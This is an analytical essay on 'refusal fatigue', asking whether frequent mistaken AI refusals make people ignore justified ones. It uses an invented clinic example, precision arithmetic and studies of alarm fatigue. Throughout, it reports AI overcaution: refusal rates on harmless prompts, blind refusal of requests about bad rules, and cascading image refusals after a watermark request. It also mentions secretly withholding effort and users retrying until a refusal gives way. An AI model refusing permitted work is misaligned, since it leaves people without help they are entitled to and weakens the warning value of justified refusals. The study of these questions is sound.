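# Refusal fatigue: whether frequent AI refusals stop people from heeding justified ones

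## What is a refusal supposed to tell people, and what would refusal fatigue be?

A refusal is a response in which an AI system openly declines all or part of a request. Developers build refusals in mostly to prevent harm. OpenAI (2025), for instance, wants its models to obey instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that meets the underlying need but leaves out the dangerous detail. A refusal can also alert people to a mistake in the instruction, in the policy behind it, or in the AI system itself. Refusal fatigue would occur if people met so many refusals that they stopped heeding the justified ones, and so missed these alerts. The term has no established literature. It echoes "alarm fatigue" and "alert fatigue", which occur when hospital staff stop responding properly to alarms or on-screen alerts after too many false or irrelevant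 ones. Much of the relevant evidence comes from that older research, and it is unclear how far it applies to AI.

In an invented example, a clinic uses an AI assistant to draft letters and maintain patient records. Over one month, the assistant refuses several harmless requests. It won't summarise a note that mentions an overdose or tell a nurse the maximum dose of a common painkiller. It also won't draft a letter to an employer that the patient requested, because the letter contains health information. Staff learn to rephrase their requests or paste the text into a different chatbot. Then a receptionist asks the assistant to add a note about a visit three weeks ago and date it as though the doctor had written it on the day of the visit. The assistant refuses. The receptionist assumes this refusal is as unwarranted as the earlier ones and types in the backdated note by hand.

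This time the assistant was right. CGS Medicare (2016), a contractor for the US public health insurance programme, sets out the rules on late entries in medical records. A clinic may add one if the entry is clearly marked as late, shows its author and date, and leaves the original content identifiable. Reviewers must disregard entries that break these rules, even if the clinic then loses its payment. So the receptionist had a good alternative, which was to write the note and label it as late.

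Suppose also that the receptionist asked because the clinic's manager runs a weekly checklist that flags every visit without a same-day note, and staff have been clearing the flags by backdating notes. If anybody had followed up on even one refusal, they could have discovered the checklist and many unreliable records.

Three parties matter in this story. The receptionist is the user, the person making the request. The clinic is the operator, the organisation that deploys the AI system and writes its standing instructions. The developer trained the underlying model and has probably never heard of the clinic. (Usage varies: in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, "developers" are the people who build products on the model, so roughly the operators.)

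### Withholding and informing

By itself, the refusal to backdate only withheld the assistant's help. That works even if nobody reads the refusal, but it removes only one way of getting the job done, which is very little in a clinic where staff can do the backdating themselves at a keyboard. Withholding help matters more where the AI's help is hard to replace.

The refusal also carried information, namely that something was wrong with the request. Information does nothing until somebody looks.

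Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that it is "meaningless" to let machines refuse without enabling them to give reasons. This looks too strong, because a refusal can protect people simply by withholding an action. In one of their own examples, a robot guide dog won't step into the road because a driver is running a red light, and its owner stays out of the car's path whether or not the dog explains itself. The claim is much more plausible when the purpose of a refusal is to inform. They point out that reasons let the user judge whether the machine is right, whether overriding it makes sense, and what liability the user would take on by insisting. Under their scheme, people could not override a refusal that protects bystanders, but they could override one based on law or ethics if they understood the violation and accepted responsibility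 for it. A refusal to backdate would presumably be overridable. Once the user insisted, withholding would protect nobody, and the refusal's only remaining value would be what the user had learned before insisting.

Developers do not always ask for that much. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says the model should be a "transparent conscientious objector" that makes clear it isn't helping but need not share its reasons. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can seek assistance elsewhere. This is honest and often what a user needs, but it is a weak warning because a bare "no" and an invitation to go elsewhere give the receptionist nothing to check.

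An assistant that withholds help must at least say so. Anthropic rules out secretly withholding effort. In the clinic, an assistant that quietly left the date blank, or filed a deliberately useless note, would withhold its help without telling anyone. An assistant can also state a concern and still help. It could enter the note under today's date and say that the requested date would have made the record false, or it could carry out a more innocent instruction while voicing a doubt about it. Here, "objection" means any refusal, or any concern stated without a refusal, that implies something is wrong with the request.

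### From refusal to correction

A correction is a change that someone makes to an instruction, a policy or a model because an objection led them to investigate. For a refusal to lead to a correction, someone has to notice it, take it seriously, examine it, trace it to a cause and act on that cause.

Researchers who study warnings have long used chains like this. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) follows a message from its source to a receiver, who must switch attention to it, keep attention on it, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to respond, and finally comply. A failure at any stage can stop the process. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* provides a similar checklist for computer security. Both models end with the behaviour of the person who received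 the warning. In the clinic, that would be the receptionist labelling the note as late, which is a good result but leaves the manager's checklist unchanged. Tracing and acting are extra steps that usually involve other people.

A refusal can go unnoticed because no one is there to see it. Anthropic warns its models that operators often do not monitor conversations in real time, and that some run automated pipelines with no human user. If the clinic filed its notes through a nightly batch job, the refusal would sit in a log. People can also miss a refusal through habituation, which Cranor defines as the tendency of a stimulus to lose its impact as people grow accustomed to it. They can stop noticing a warning even if it has been right every time.

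After the clinic's month of silly refusals, the receptionist still sees the message but discounts it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) raises the possibility that people read an occasional refusal as caution and repeated refusals as incompetence. Cranor describes a related danger in security software, where frequent, interrupting warnings about minor hazards, or about hazards that users can't avoid, may lead people to ignore similar warnings about severe ones. The main worry about refusal fatigue is that people who have rightly dismissed many refusals will also dismiss a justified one.

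A receptionist who takes the refusal seriously still needs time to examine it and some content to examine. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the reasons given in the refusals. About 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% claimed inability. The mix varied widely by model. Of the refusals from Claude Opus 4.6, 92% gave ethical reasons, while 92% of those from the older GPT-4o gave none. An ethical reason is better than none because it names what is wrong with the act. But it directs attention to the request and the person who made it, and the clinic's trouble started with a checklist that the assistant may never have seen. These figures come from plainly harmful requests, so the split for everyday office work could be quite different. The study also analysed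 only what the models wrote, not how readers reacted.

Even conscientious people who ignore nothing can fail to trace a problem to its cause. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) drew on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals and recorded 194 small failures, such as missing supplies, broken equipment and wrong information. They use the term "first-order problem solving" for compensating for a problem to finish the task, by fetching whatever is missing. ECRI's *Reporting and second-order problem solving can turn short-term fixes into long-term remedies* reports that 93% of the nurses in a study by Edmondson took the quick fix. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that the nurses had nothing left over after looking after the patient in front of them, and that the hospitals had no mechanism for learning from individual failures. Similarly,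 a receptionist who obeys the refusal, labels the note as late and moves on has finished the task without correcting the cause, even though the refusal worked as a warning and there was no fatigue.

The last step is acting on the refusal, which is difficult when the person who sees it can't fix the problem. The receptionist cannot rewrite the checklist, and the manager, who can, has not seen the refusal. Neither can retrain the model that refused over painkiller doses all month, though those refusals were also useful as evidence of a fault in the assistant or its instructions. Anthropic promises to treat conflicts between its specific guidelines and its broader principles as signals that the guidelines need revising, but this helps only with the conflicts it learns about.

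### What would count as fatigue

Whether staff responded well to a refusal depends on whether it was justified. A refusal is justified if the request should not go ahead as given, and mistaken if the request was acceptable. Researchers also call mistaken refusals over-refusals or false refusals. Anthropic's list of typical mistakes includes citing possible but highly unlikely harms and judging a request harmful from its superficial features. Rephrasing a request or taking it to another system is sensible after a mistaken refusal, but doing so after a justified one defeats the refusal's purpose.

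Sorting refusals into these groups takes judgement, and people will sometimes disagree. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* reports a test of 18 models on 1,290 requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models strongly tended to refuse, even when the rule was plainly indefensible. Anyone who counts those refusals as mistaken has to judge that the rule was bad.

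"Responding well" needs a definition too. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of 22 creative writers, defines accepting a refusal as being willing to reflect on it instead of wanting to ignore or bypass it, for example by using a different AI system. The study found that acceptance is a matter of degree. Reflection is a reasonable minimum because it does not require people to agree with the AI. If the refusal is justified, the person would ideally then drop the request, change it, or take the problem to someone who can deal with it.

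The best model for measuring refusal fatigue is medicine's work on alert fatigue, though that concept is less settled than the term suggests. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of the alerts that hospital software shows to clinicians, to learn how researchers decide that alert fatigue is present. Only one review gave explicit criteria for identifying fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

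Ray and colleagues instead recommend measuring a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences on how people engage with alerts. Adapted to AI, refusal fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses to justified refusals, caused by exposure to earlier refusals. If a clinic's staff ignored the assistant from the first day, the clinic has a problem other than fatigue, because responses never fell. A two-week drop during flu season doesn't count either, because it isn't sustained. Nor does a decline that happens because the clinic hired new staff who never learned the rules on records, since earlier refusals didn't cause it. Ray and colleagues call their measure hypothetical and say it needs testing, and applying it to AI refusals adds a further assumption.

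The definition leaves out the overall share of refusals that people dismiss. That number is the easiest to collect, but it doesn't show whether people are dismissing the right refusals. Suppose the clinic's assistant refuses 100 requests, 90 of them mistakenly. If staff dismiss those 90 and heed the other ten, the dismissal rate is 90% and they have judged every refusal correctly. If they stop reading the refusals and dismiss nine in ten of each kind, they dismiss 81 mistaken refusals and nine justified ones, and the rate is still 90%. Hospital override rates have the same weakness when nobody has checked which overrides were appropriate.

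Ray and colleagues distinguish such cases by comparing override rates across types of alert. Fatigue is more plausible when the rates are similarly high for every type, relevant or not. They apply this test to a study of medication alerts for outpatients, in which warnings about drug interactions had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Clinicians were still treating different alerts differently. Ray and colleagues think clinicians may have underestimated the interaction warnings, either through misjudgement or because the alerts were badly designed.

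In the clinic, a researcher could compare how often staff dismiss refusals about record-keeping and refusals about painkiller doses. If staff dismiss 85% of each, they have probably stopped telling them apart. If they dismiss 95% of the dosing refusals and 30% of the record-keeping ones, at least some staff are still reading them. But rates from a single point in time can't show whether refusal fatigue has set in. If the rates are equal, staff may never have distinguished between the refusals, and if they differ, the 30% might have been 5% in the assistant's first week. The comparison therefore needs a baseline, which is hard to keep stable with AI because developers update their models and the clinic's logs don't capture dismissals by users who switch to another chatbot.

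The best remedy depends on why people ignore alerts. If they dismiss every alert, cutting the irrelevant ones makes them more likely to heed the rest. If they misjudge one important kind of alert, Ray and colleagues expect that making its severity clear would help more than cutting alerts. They also warn that narrowing the alerts could create dangerous false negatives, where the software gives no warning of a real hazard.

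## How much does a refusal reveal when many refusals are mistaken?

The clinic's staff had seen a month of mistaken refusals before the justified one arrived. How much attention they owed it depends on precision, the share of all refusals that are justified. (Medical papers call the same figure positive predictive value.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives precision from three quantities:

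- *b*, the share of requests that are bad, meaning that they should not go ahead as given
- *c*, the catch rate, meaning the share of bad requests that the assistant refuses
- *m*, the mistaken-refusal rate, meaning the share of acceptable requests that the assistant refuses

Of all the requests it receives, the assistant rightly refuses a fraction *b* × *c* and mistakenly refuses a fraction (1 − *b*) × *m*. Dividing the justified refusals by all refusals gives

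precision = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *m*)

Suppose staff send the assistant 10,000 requests over a year, and 50 of them are bad. If the assistant refuses 90% of those 50, it makes 45 justified refusals. Any refusals among the other 9,950 requests are mistaken.

| Mistaken-refusal rate | Justified refusals | Mistaken refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | about 498 | 8% |
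| 0.5% | 45 | about 50 | 47% |
| 0.05% | 45 | about 5 | 90% |

Acceptable requests outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1, so wrongly refusing 5% of them produces about ten mistaken refusals for every bad request. The 5% rate can sound tolerable because the assistant still helps with the other 95% of acceptable requests.

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before a refusal, the odds that a request is bad are 1 to 199. A refusal multiplies those odds by *c*/*m*, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. With *c* at 90% and *m* at 5%, the ratio is 18, so the odds become 18 to 199, or about 8%. Catching every bad request would raise the ratio only to 20 and precision to 9%. Cutting the mistaken-refusal rate by a factor of ten would raise the ratio to 180. When bad requests are rare and the assistant already catches most of them, the value of a refusal as a warning depends almost entirely on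 how rarely the assistant refuses acceptable requests.

### When a refusal is worth checking

Checking a refusal takes time, so it makes sense only if it pays for itself on average. A reader should examine a refusal when

precision × benefit of catching a real problem > cost of checking

or, put another way, when precision exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. If a check takes three minutes and catching a real problem saves half an hour of trouble later, the threshold is 10%.

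With a mistaken-refusal rate of 5%, precision falls below that level. Checking all 543 refusals would take about 27 hours and save 22.5. A sensible reader who knew this would ignore every refusal, including the 45 justified ones, without being tired or careless. It would still count as refusal fatigue if staff began by checking refusals and gave up once they learned how few were worth the time. With a rate of 0.5%, checking all 95 refusals would take less than five hours and save the same 22.5, so the same reader would check them all. Checking every refusal takes more time than it saves once the mistaken-refusal rate exceeds about 4.1%.

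Real people seldom switch so sharply, and many respond to alarms roughly in proportion to how often the alarms are right. The threshold also falls as the stakes rise. If a falsified record would take the clinic a full working day to correct, the threshold drops to 0.6%, and even refusals with 8% precision are worth checking. But the receptionist spends the three minutes, while most of the benefit goes to the clinic and its patients. A receptionist with a queue at the desk may reasonably feel that the threshold is far above 10%, even though the clinic's owner would put it near zero.

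The calculation also treats all refusals alike, but readers can often distinguish between types. Suppose 42 of the 543 refusals concern record-keeping and 30 of those are justified, while only 15 of the other 501 are. Precision is then 71% for record-keeping and 3% for everything else. Someone who checks only the 42 record-keeping refusals finds 30 real problems. So the 8% average justifies ignoring every refusal only if readers can't tell the types apart, or have stopped reading closely enough to try.

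### Fewer mistakes at the price of fewer catches

Reducing mistaken refusals can also make the assistant miss more bad requests. Suppose the developer loosens the assistant so that the mistaken-refusal rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the catch rate also falls, from 90% to 60%. The assistant now makes 30 justified refusals and about 50 mistaken ones. Precision is 38%, well above the 10% threshold, so the reader examines every refusal. The reader now examines 30 justified refusals instead of none, but the assistant fulfils 20 bad requests instead of five.

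Whether this is an improvement depends on how many bad actions the strict assistant prevents just by withholding help. If staff can easily do the work by hand, as with the backdated note, it prevents none. They ignore all 45 justified refusals and do the work themselves, so all 50 bad requests lead to bad actions. With the looser assistant only 20 do, assuming that anyone who examines a justified refusal drops the request. If nobody can do the work without the AI, the strict assistant allows five bad actions and the looser one allows 20. The strict assistant prevents more bad actions overall if withholding help alone would stop more than two thirds of the 45 bad requests it refuses, even though nobody reads its refusals.

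That count treats all bad requests as equally serious. If the 15 extra requests include a catastrophic one, examining 30 record-keeping problems well doesn't make up for it.

Anthropic faced this choice in 2026 with Claude Fable 5. The company set the system to pass certain requests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a less capable model. This "fallback" is a partial refusal, because the stronger model declines and a weaker one responds. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company's Dianne Penn called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that they would divert some legitimate scientific work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It reasoned that misuse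 could be catastrophic and that the model could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. If that is right, withholding the stronger model's help matters a great deal, and the strict setting is easy to defend.

Such a block is almost worthless as a warning, though. If a filter stops every biology question, the catch rate and the mistaken-refusal rate are both 100% and the likelihood ratio is 1. A nurse whose question triggers the filter learns only that the question was about biology. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Even if the original filter had blocked everything, and every fallback removed had been on an acceptable question, the ratio would have risen only to about 7, lower than in the worst row of the table. Anthropic also still deliberately blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology,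 because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. A vaccine researcher would call many of those blocks mistaken, while Anthropic would call them necessary for safety until it has a way to verify who is asking.

### Why a reader may not notice an improvement

Suppose the developer cuts the mistaken-refusal rate from 5% to 0.5% while keeping the catch rate at 90%. Precision rises from 8% to 47%, so readers who had stopped examining refusals should start again, but first they have to find out that refusals have become more reliable.

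People's own experience is a poor guide to which refusals are justified. Working around a justified refusal usually causes no harm that they can see, so it feels like proof that the assistant was being silly, just as working around a mistaken one does. For example, if a receptionist dismisses a refusal and backdates a note, it looks like any other note in the file. An auditor may find it two years later, but by then nobody will connect it with the refusal.

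An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the harm comes to light in one in 20 cases where someone ignored a justified refusal. Before the improvement, staff who ignored every refusal would learn that about two of 543 had been right, or 0.4%. After the improvement, they would learn of about two in 95. Precision would seem to them to be 2%, when it is actually 47%. Because 2% is still below the 10% threshold, they would keep ignoring refusals. Their experience alone would bring them back over the threshold only if the harm came to light in more than one case in five.

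Users might notice that an assistant refuses less often than it used to. This is weak evidence that its refusals are now more often justified, because it would also refuse less if it had stopped catching bad requests.

Checking a few refusals would settle the matter. If staff spent 15 minutes looking into five refusals picked at random, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that was justified. But a reader who believes that only 2% of refusals are justified would put that chance at about 11%, so the check that would correct this belief looks like a waste of time to them.

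### Refusals that disappear on a second try

Users who doubt a refusal often send the request again. If the assistant then complies, the earlier refusal loses much of its weight as evidence.

If each attempt is an independent draw, the assistant that refuses 90% of bad requests and 0.5% of acceptable ones will refuse once and then comply when the request is repeated for 9% of bad requests (0.9 × 0.1) and about 0.5% of acceptable ones (0.005 × 0.995). Once it complies, the likelihood ratio falls from 180 to 18, and the chance that the request was bad falls from 47% to 8%. That chance is below the threshold again, and the reader has no more reason to worry than after a refusal from the assistant with ten times as many mistaken refusals.

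By the same logic, two refusals in a row would mean a probability of more than 99% that the request is bad. That figure is far too high because it assumes the refusals are independent. An assistant that refuses whenever it sees the word "overdose" will do so every time, so the tenth refusal adds no information to the first. Assuming independence can also understate how much a repeated refusal reveals, depending on where the model is inconsistent.

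Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each. The runs varied the random seed and the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Another model sorted each response into refusal, partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed category at least once. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely next word, 5% to 12% changed category, though some of those changes were noise from the sorting model.

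So most prompts got the same treatment all 20 times, which means the responses to a given prompt were far from independent. The unstable prompts were mostly ones where people might reasonably disagree about the harm. Copyright prompts were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses fell into the same category. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable. If larger models behave similarly, a refusal that disappears on a retry suggests a borderline request, and a user has some excuse for ignoring it. However, the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones, and Larsen sent them no acceptable requests, so the results don't show how often a mistaken refusal would disappear on a retry.

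Retrying can also work for people whose requests should be refused. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 41% of the time. A user who succeeds on the fifth try probably won't conclude that the four refusals were correct and the final answer was a mistake.

Reviewers quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that the model sometimes became less strict about a limit it had already set as a long conversation went on. With some drug-related requests, it refused the explicit question and then gave closely related practical detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Many of these responses discouraged drug use, and Anthropic graded them strictly. But a user who gets most of an answer straight after a refusal has little reason to treat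 the refusal as a serious warning.

Refusals can also depend on things unrelated to whether the request is acceptable. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models routine language tasks, such as judging whether a text was polite or offensive, and added personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The rate of mistaken refusals varied significantly between models, and in some models certain personas raised it further. Personas mattered less in more capable models.

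What a refusal reveals can also change over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel, and early the next month GPT-5 began refusing some about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The passages were still ordinary encyclopedia text, so the model or its filters had changed. Months of experience with an assistant's refusals can therefore become outdated overnight, as it starts refusing more or less often.

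A refusal can cause further refusals. In 30 test conversations, ChatGPT running GPT-5.1 rightly refused to remove the watermark from a copyrighted image. It then refused 116 of 120 requests for unrelated, harmless images later in the same conversations, though it still fulfilled requests for text. In ten conversations without the watermark request, it refused none of 40. Only about one in five of the image refusals in the 30 conversations was justified. A user who kept going might wrongly conclude that the first refusal was a mistake too. The tests covered one product on one web interface, and it is unclear how common this behaviour is in others.

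### What the measurements show

Early tests of mistaken refusals used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest has 250 of them, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and OR-Bench has 80,000. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that OR-Bench's comparison of 32 models found a correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless prompts. At that time, a developer who wanted more justified refusals could also expect more mistaken ones.

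Leading models now do much better on prompts of this type. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages and 16 policy areas on requests that touch sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. With no operator instructions, the model refused none of these requests. On Anthropic's consumer site, where the company adds its own standing instructions, it refused 0.34%. Three other recent Claude models refused 0.01% to 0.59% without instructions and 0.47% to 1.54% on the site.

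These figures still show the old trade-off, on a smaller scale. The instructions that raised Fable 5.1's mistaken refusals from zero to 0.34% also raised the share of harmful requests it handled harmlessly from 94.67% to 99.53%. At the consumer-site rates, the example of 10,000 requests would produce about 50 justified refusals and 34 mistaken ones, a precision of 60%. This is only a rough illustration, because a "harmless" response may be a safe redirection instead of a refusal. Still, a mistaken-refusal rate of a third of one per cent could make two refusals in five mistaken if only one request in 200 is harmful. Even a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out a few mistaken refusals among thousands of requests, because the true rate may be too small to appear in a test.

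Users may also see many more refusals than these rates suggest, because Anthropic tested the model without the separate filters it uses in its products. The company expects Fable 5.1's filters to block fewer acceptable requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5's. It says they will still block some harmless cybersecurity work out of caution. It makes no difference to a programmer whether the model or a filter blocked the request.

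Other developers' models have refused more often. Dai and colleagues found that the systems they monitored in the summer of 2025 refused to repeat between 1.2% and 3.9% of the Wikipedia passages, with GPT-5 refusing less than GPT-4.1 on nearly every topic. Some of those refusals reflect national policy more than safety concerns. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, often refused topics that are sensitive in China. Since the task was only to repeat neutral text, few of these refusals seem justified.

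Catch rates vary even more. The 16 models that Li and colleagues tested complied at least partly with 21% of 200 harmful prompts, which puts the average catch rate below 80%. Several of the models were old or small, and the average is a poor guide to how well the best ones do.

### Refusals about bad rules

The lowest mistaken-refusal rates come from requests that are easy to recognise as harmless. *Blind Refusal*, by Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, studied requests to get around unjust or absurd rules, where recognising harmlessness takes judgement. Some rules came from an authority with no right to impose them, such as a regulator acting outside its jurisdiction. Others were flawed in themselves, applied unfairly, or reasonable in general but open to an exception in the user's situation. The control cases involved sound rules, which a good assistant should not help anyone evade.

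The researchers collected more than 23,000 responses from 18 model versions in seven families, including Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. They used another model to classify whether each response gave the user help they could act on. All other responses counted as refusals, including those that offered only sympathy or advice to complain through official channels. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these classifications and almost always agreed.

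The models refused 75.4% of the time when the rule was indefensible and 95.8% of the time when it was sound. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.3, compared with 18 in the worst row of the clinic example. So when a model refuses to help a user evade a rule, the user learns almost nothing about whether the rule deserves to be followed.

Part of the explanation might be that helping required dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computers, whether or not the rule was justified. The researchers flagged 57% of the cases with bad rules for this reason. The models still refused 59.6% of the remaining cases, where the ratio was only about 1.6.

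Individual models failed in different ways. Versions of GPT-5.4 refused about nine in ten requests to evade indefensible rules, so their ratio could not have exceeded about 1.1 even if they had refused every request about a sound rule. Grok-4 refused far less, 42% of the time for bad rules and 66.5% for sound ones. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar describe it as more permissive, not more discerning, which seems right about its judgement. Yet its ratio is 1.6, so a refusal from Grok-4 was slightly more informative than the average refusal in the study. The trade-off, as with the clinic, is that it helped with a third of the requests to evade sound rules.

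The models' written responses were much more informative than whether they refused. They discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of the cases with bad rules and only 4.5% of the cases with sound ones, a ratio of about 13. More than half of the refusals over bad rules included such a discussion, so users who stopped reading at "I can't help with that" would often have missed signs that the rule was questionable. The true ratio may be lower, because the judging model knew which kind of case it was reading and human reviewers found that it credited models with this sort of discussion too readily.

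The 75% figure covers only requests to break rules, which are presumably a small part of what people ask for, so it should not go into the precision formula as a general mistaken-refusal rate. Another AI model wrote the cases, and the researchers kept only those where a reasonable person would immediately agree that the rule was bad. Real requests are often less clear-cut. An employee who calls a workplace rule absurd may be leaving out the reason for it, and an assistant that hears only one side has some grounds for caution. *Blind Refusal* is better evidence that mistaken refusals can persist in areas that call for moral judgement, even after developers have nearly eliminated the ones caused by alarming words.

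### From test prompts to ordinary requests

Most of the other published rates also come from prompts chosen because a model might wrongly refuse them. Ordinary requests are mostly about spreadsheets, emails and travel, where a refusal would be strange. Suppose 2% of a user's acceptable requests resemble the test prompts, and the assistant refuses 5% of those and none of the others. It would then wrongly refuse 0.1% of the user's acceptable requests, one-fiftieth of the rate on the test.

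An assistant's mistaken-refusal rate can be low on average across all its users but high for people who handle dangerous subjects professionally. A toxicologist, a nurse on an addiction ward or a security engineer may send difficult requests all day. Their mistaken-refusal rate could be close to the rate on the test set, or above it if their requests are harder than those in the test. These professionals might most need a good warning, but they may have learned to ignore the assistant's warnings.

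The share of requests that are bad, *b*, is the least certain of the three quantities. It can't be calculated from a log of refusals, because the log mixes justified refusals with mistaken ones and leaves out every bad request that the assistant fulfilled. Somebody would have to judge a large random sample of all requests. If one request in 200 is bad, a sample of 1,000 contains five bad ones on average, but could easily contain two or nine by chance. Many bad requests also look harmless. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Much smaller wrongs can be just as hard to detect. For example, nobody can tell from the text of a clinical note alone that its date is false.

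Uncertainty about how common bad requests are matters as much as uncertainty about the model. Suppose an assistant refuses 90% of bad requests and 0.5% of acceptable ones. If one request in 20 is bad, 90% of its refusals are correct. That falls to 47% if one request in 200 is bad, and to 8% if one in 2,000 is. Staff at a clinic whose checklist pushes them to backdate notes will make more bad requests than staff at a clinic without such a checklist, so they should take the same assistant's refusals more seriously.

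## Do repeated false alarms make people ignore true ones?

The receptionist in the clinic example could have ignored the justified refusal out of habituation, after a month of seeing similar messages. The receptionist could also have reasonably discounted it because the assistant had usually been wrong, or could have been too overloaded to look into it, with a queue at the desk.

A log of dismissed refusals looks the same whichever of the three causes led to the dismissals. Researchers have looked for all three in how people respond to alarms, air traffic alerts and browser warnings. None of those studies measured responses to AI refusals, so applying their findings to refusals is an inference.

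The explanations can be told apart by what happens when the messages change.

| Explanation | Messages become more accurate but no rarer | Messages become rarer but no more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | No recovery, because the repetition continues | Attention recovers |
| Reasonable discounting | People respond more, once they learn of the improvement | No recovery |
| Overload | Little change, because people still lack time | People respond to a larger share |

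Most real improvements, such as cutting mistaken refusals, make refusals both rarer and more accurate. If people then heeded refusals more, any of the explanations could account for it. More than one explanation can also apply to the same person, since somebody short of time has more reason to rely on a source's reputation. Laboratory experiments help because they can change one factor at a time.

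### Alarms in the laboratory

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 students during a demanding computer task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they responded to about a quarter. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

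Probability matching is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. If 25% of alarms are true, ignoring them all is correct 75% of the time, while matching, or answering a random 25%, is correct only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). But matching still catches a quarter of the real problems, which ignoring every alarm would miss.

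In the clinic example, a reader who followed the cost-benefit threshold would ignore every refusal at 8% precision and check every one at 47%. A probability matcher would check about four of the 45 justified refusals at 8% and about 21 at 47%, and so would gain less from the improvement. But matchers never stop checking altogether, so they have some chance of discovering that refusals have become more reliable.

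The students' behaviour fits discounting, because their responses tracked the accuracy of the alarms. Workload seems to have played a smaller part. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation that also covers 138 students, Bliss (1993) reports that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm had significant but modest effects on response rates.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, separated the explanations more clearly in four experiments with 256 students. The students played operators in a chemical plant. About six containers of product went past each minute, and a red light came on when the alarm system classified one as faulty. The student could send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. In every condition, the alarm flagged 80% of faulty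 containers and 40% of good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied only how many containers were faulty, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. After a practice round, they told the students exactly how reliable the alarms were.

In the first experiment, the students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second round, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring alarms was rational when most were false. The experiment penalised missing a true alarm and responding to a false one equally, so ignoring the alarms produced the most correct decisions and left more time for arithmetic.

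Habituation can't explain this result, because the students who received the most alarms were also the most likely to respond. Given its fixed error rates, the alarm would have gone off for about 73 of every 100 containers in the condition where 90% of alarms were true, and about 42 in the condition where 10% were true.

The second experiment let 80 other students look up a container's data before deciding, which took about eight seconds and kept them from doing arithmetic during that time. These students almost never ignored alarms. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, they checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. They also ignored fewer alarms in the second round than in the first, the opposite of what would be expected from habituation. Students made the best decisions when alarms were least reliable. They were right about 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, compared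 with 82% when 70% were true, because they checked the unreliable alarms and accepted many of the reliable ones without checking. But checking left less time for other work. Where half the alarms or fewer were true, students completed about 61 supply orders per round, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

The third experiment nearly doubled the time each check took, to about 14 seconds, but only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth kept the shorter check but gave students another task to do at the same time. Students again ignored alarms when the alarms were least reliable, skipping most of them, but they still mostly checked when 30% of alarms were true. So overload made people ignore alarms, but mainly when the alarms were also very unreliable.

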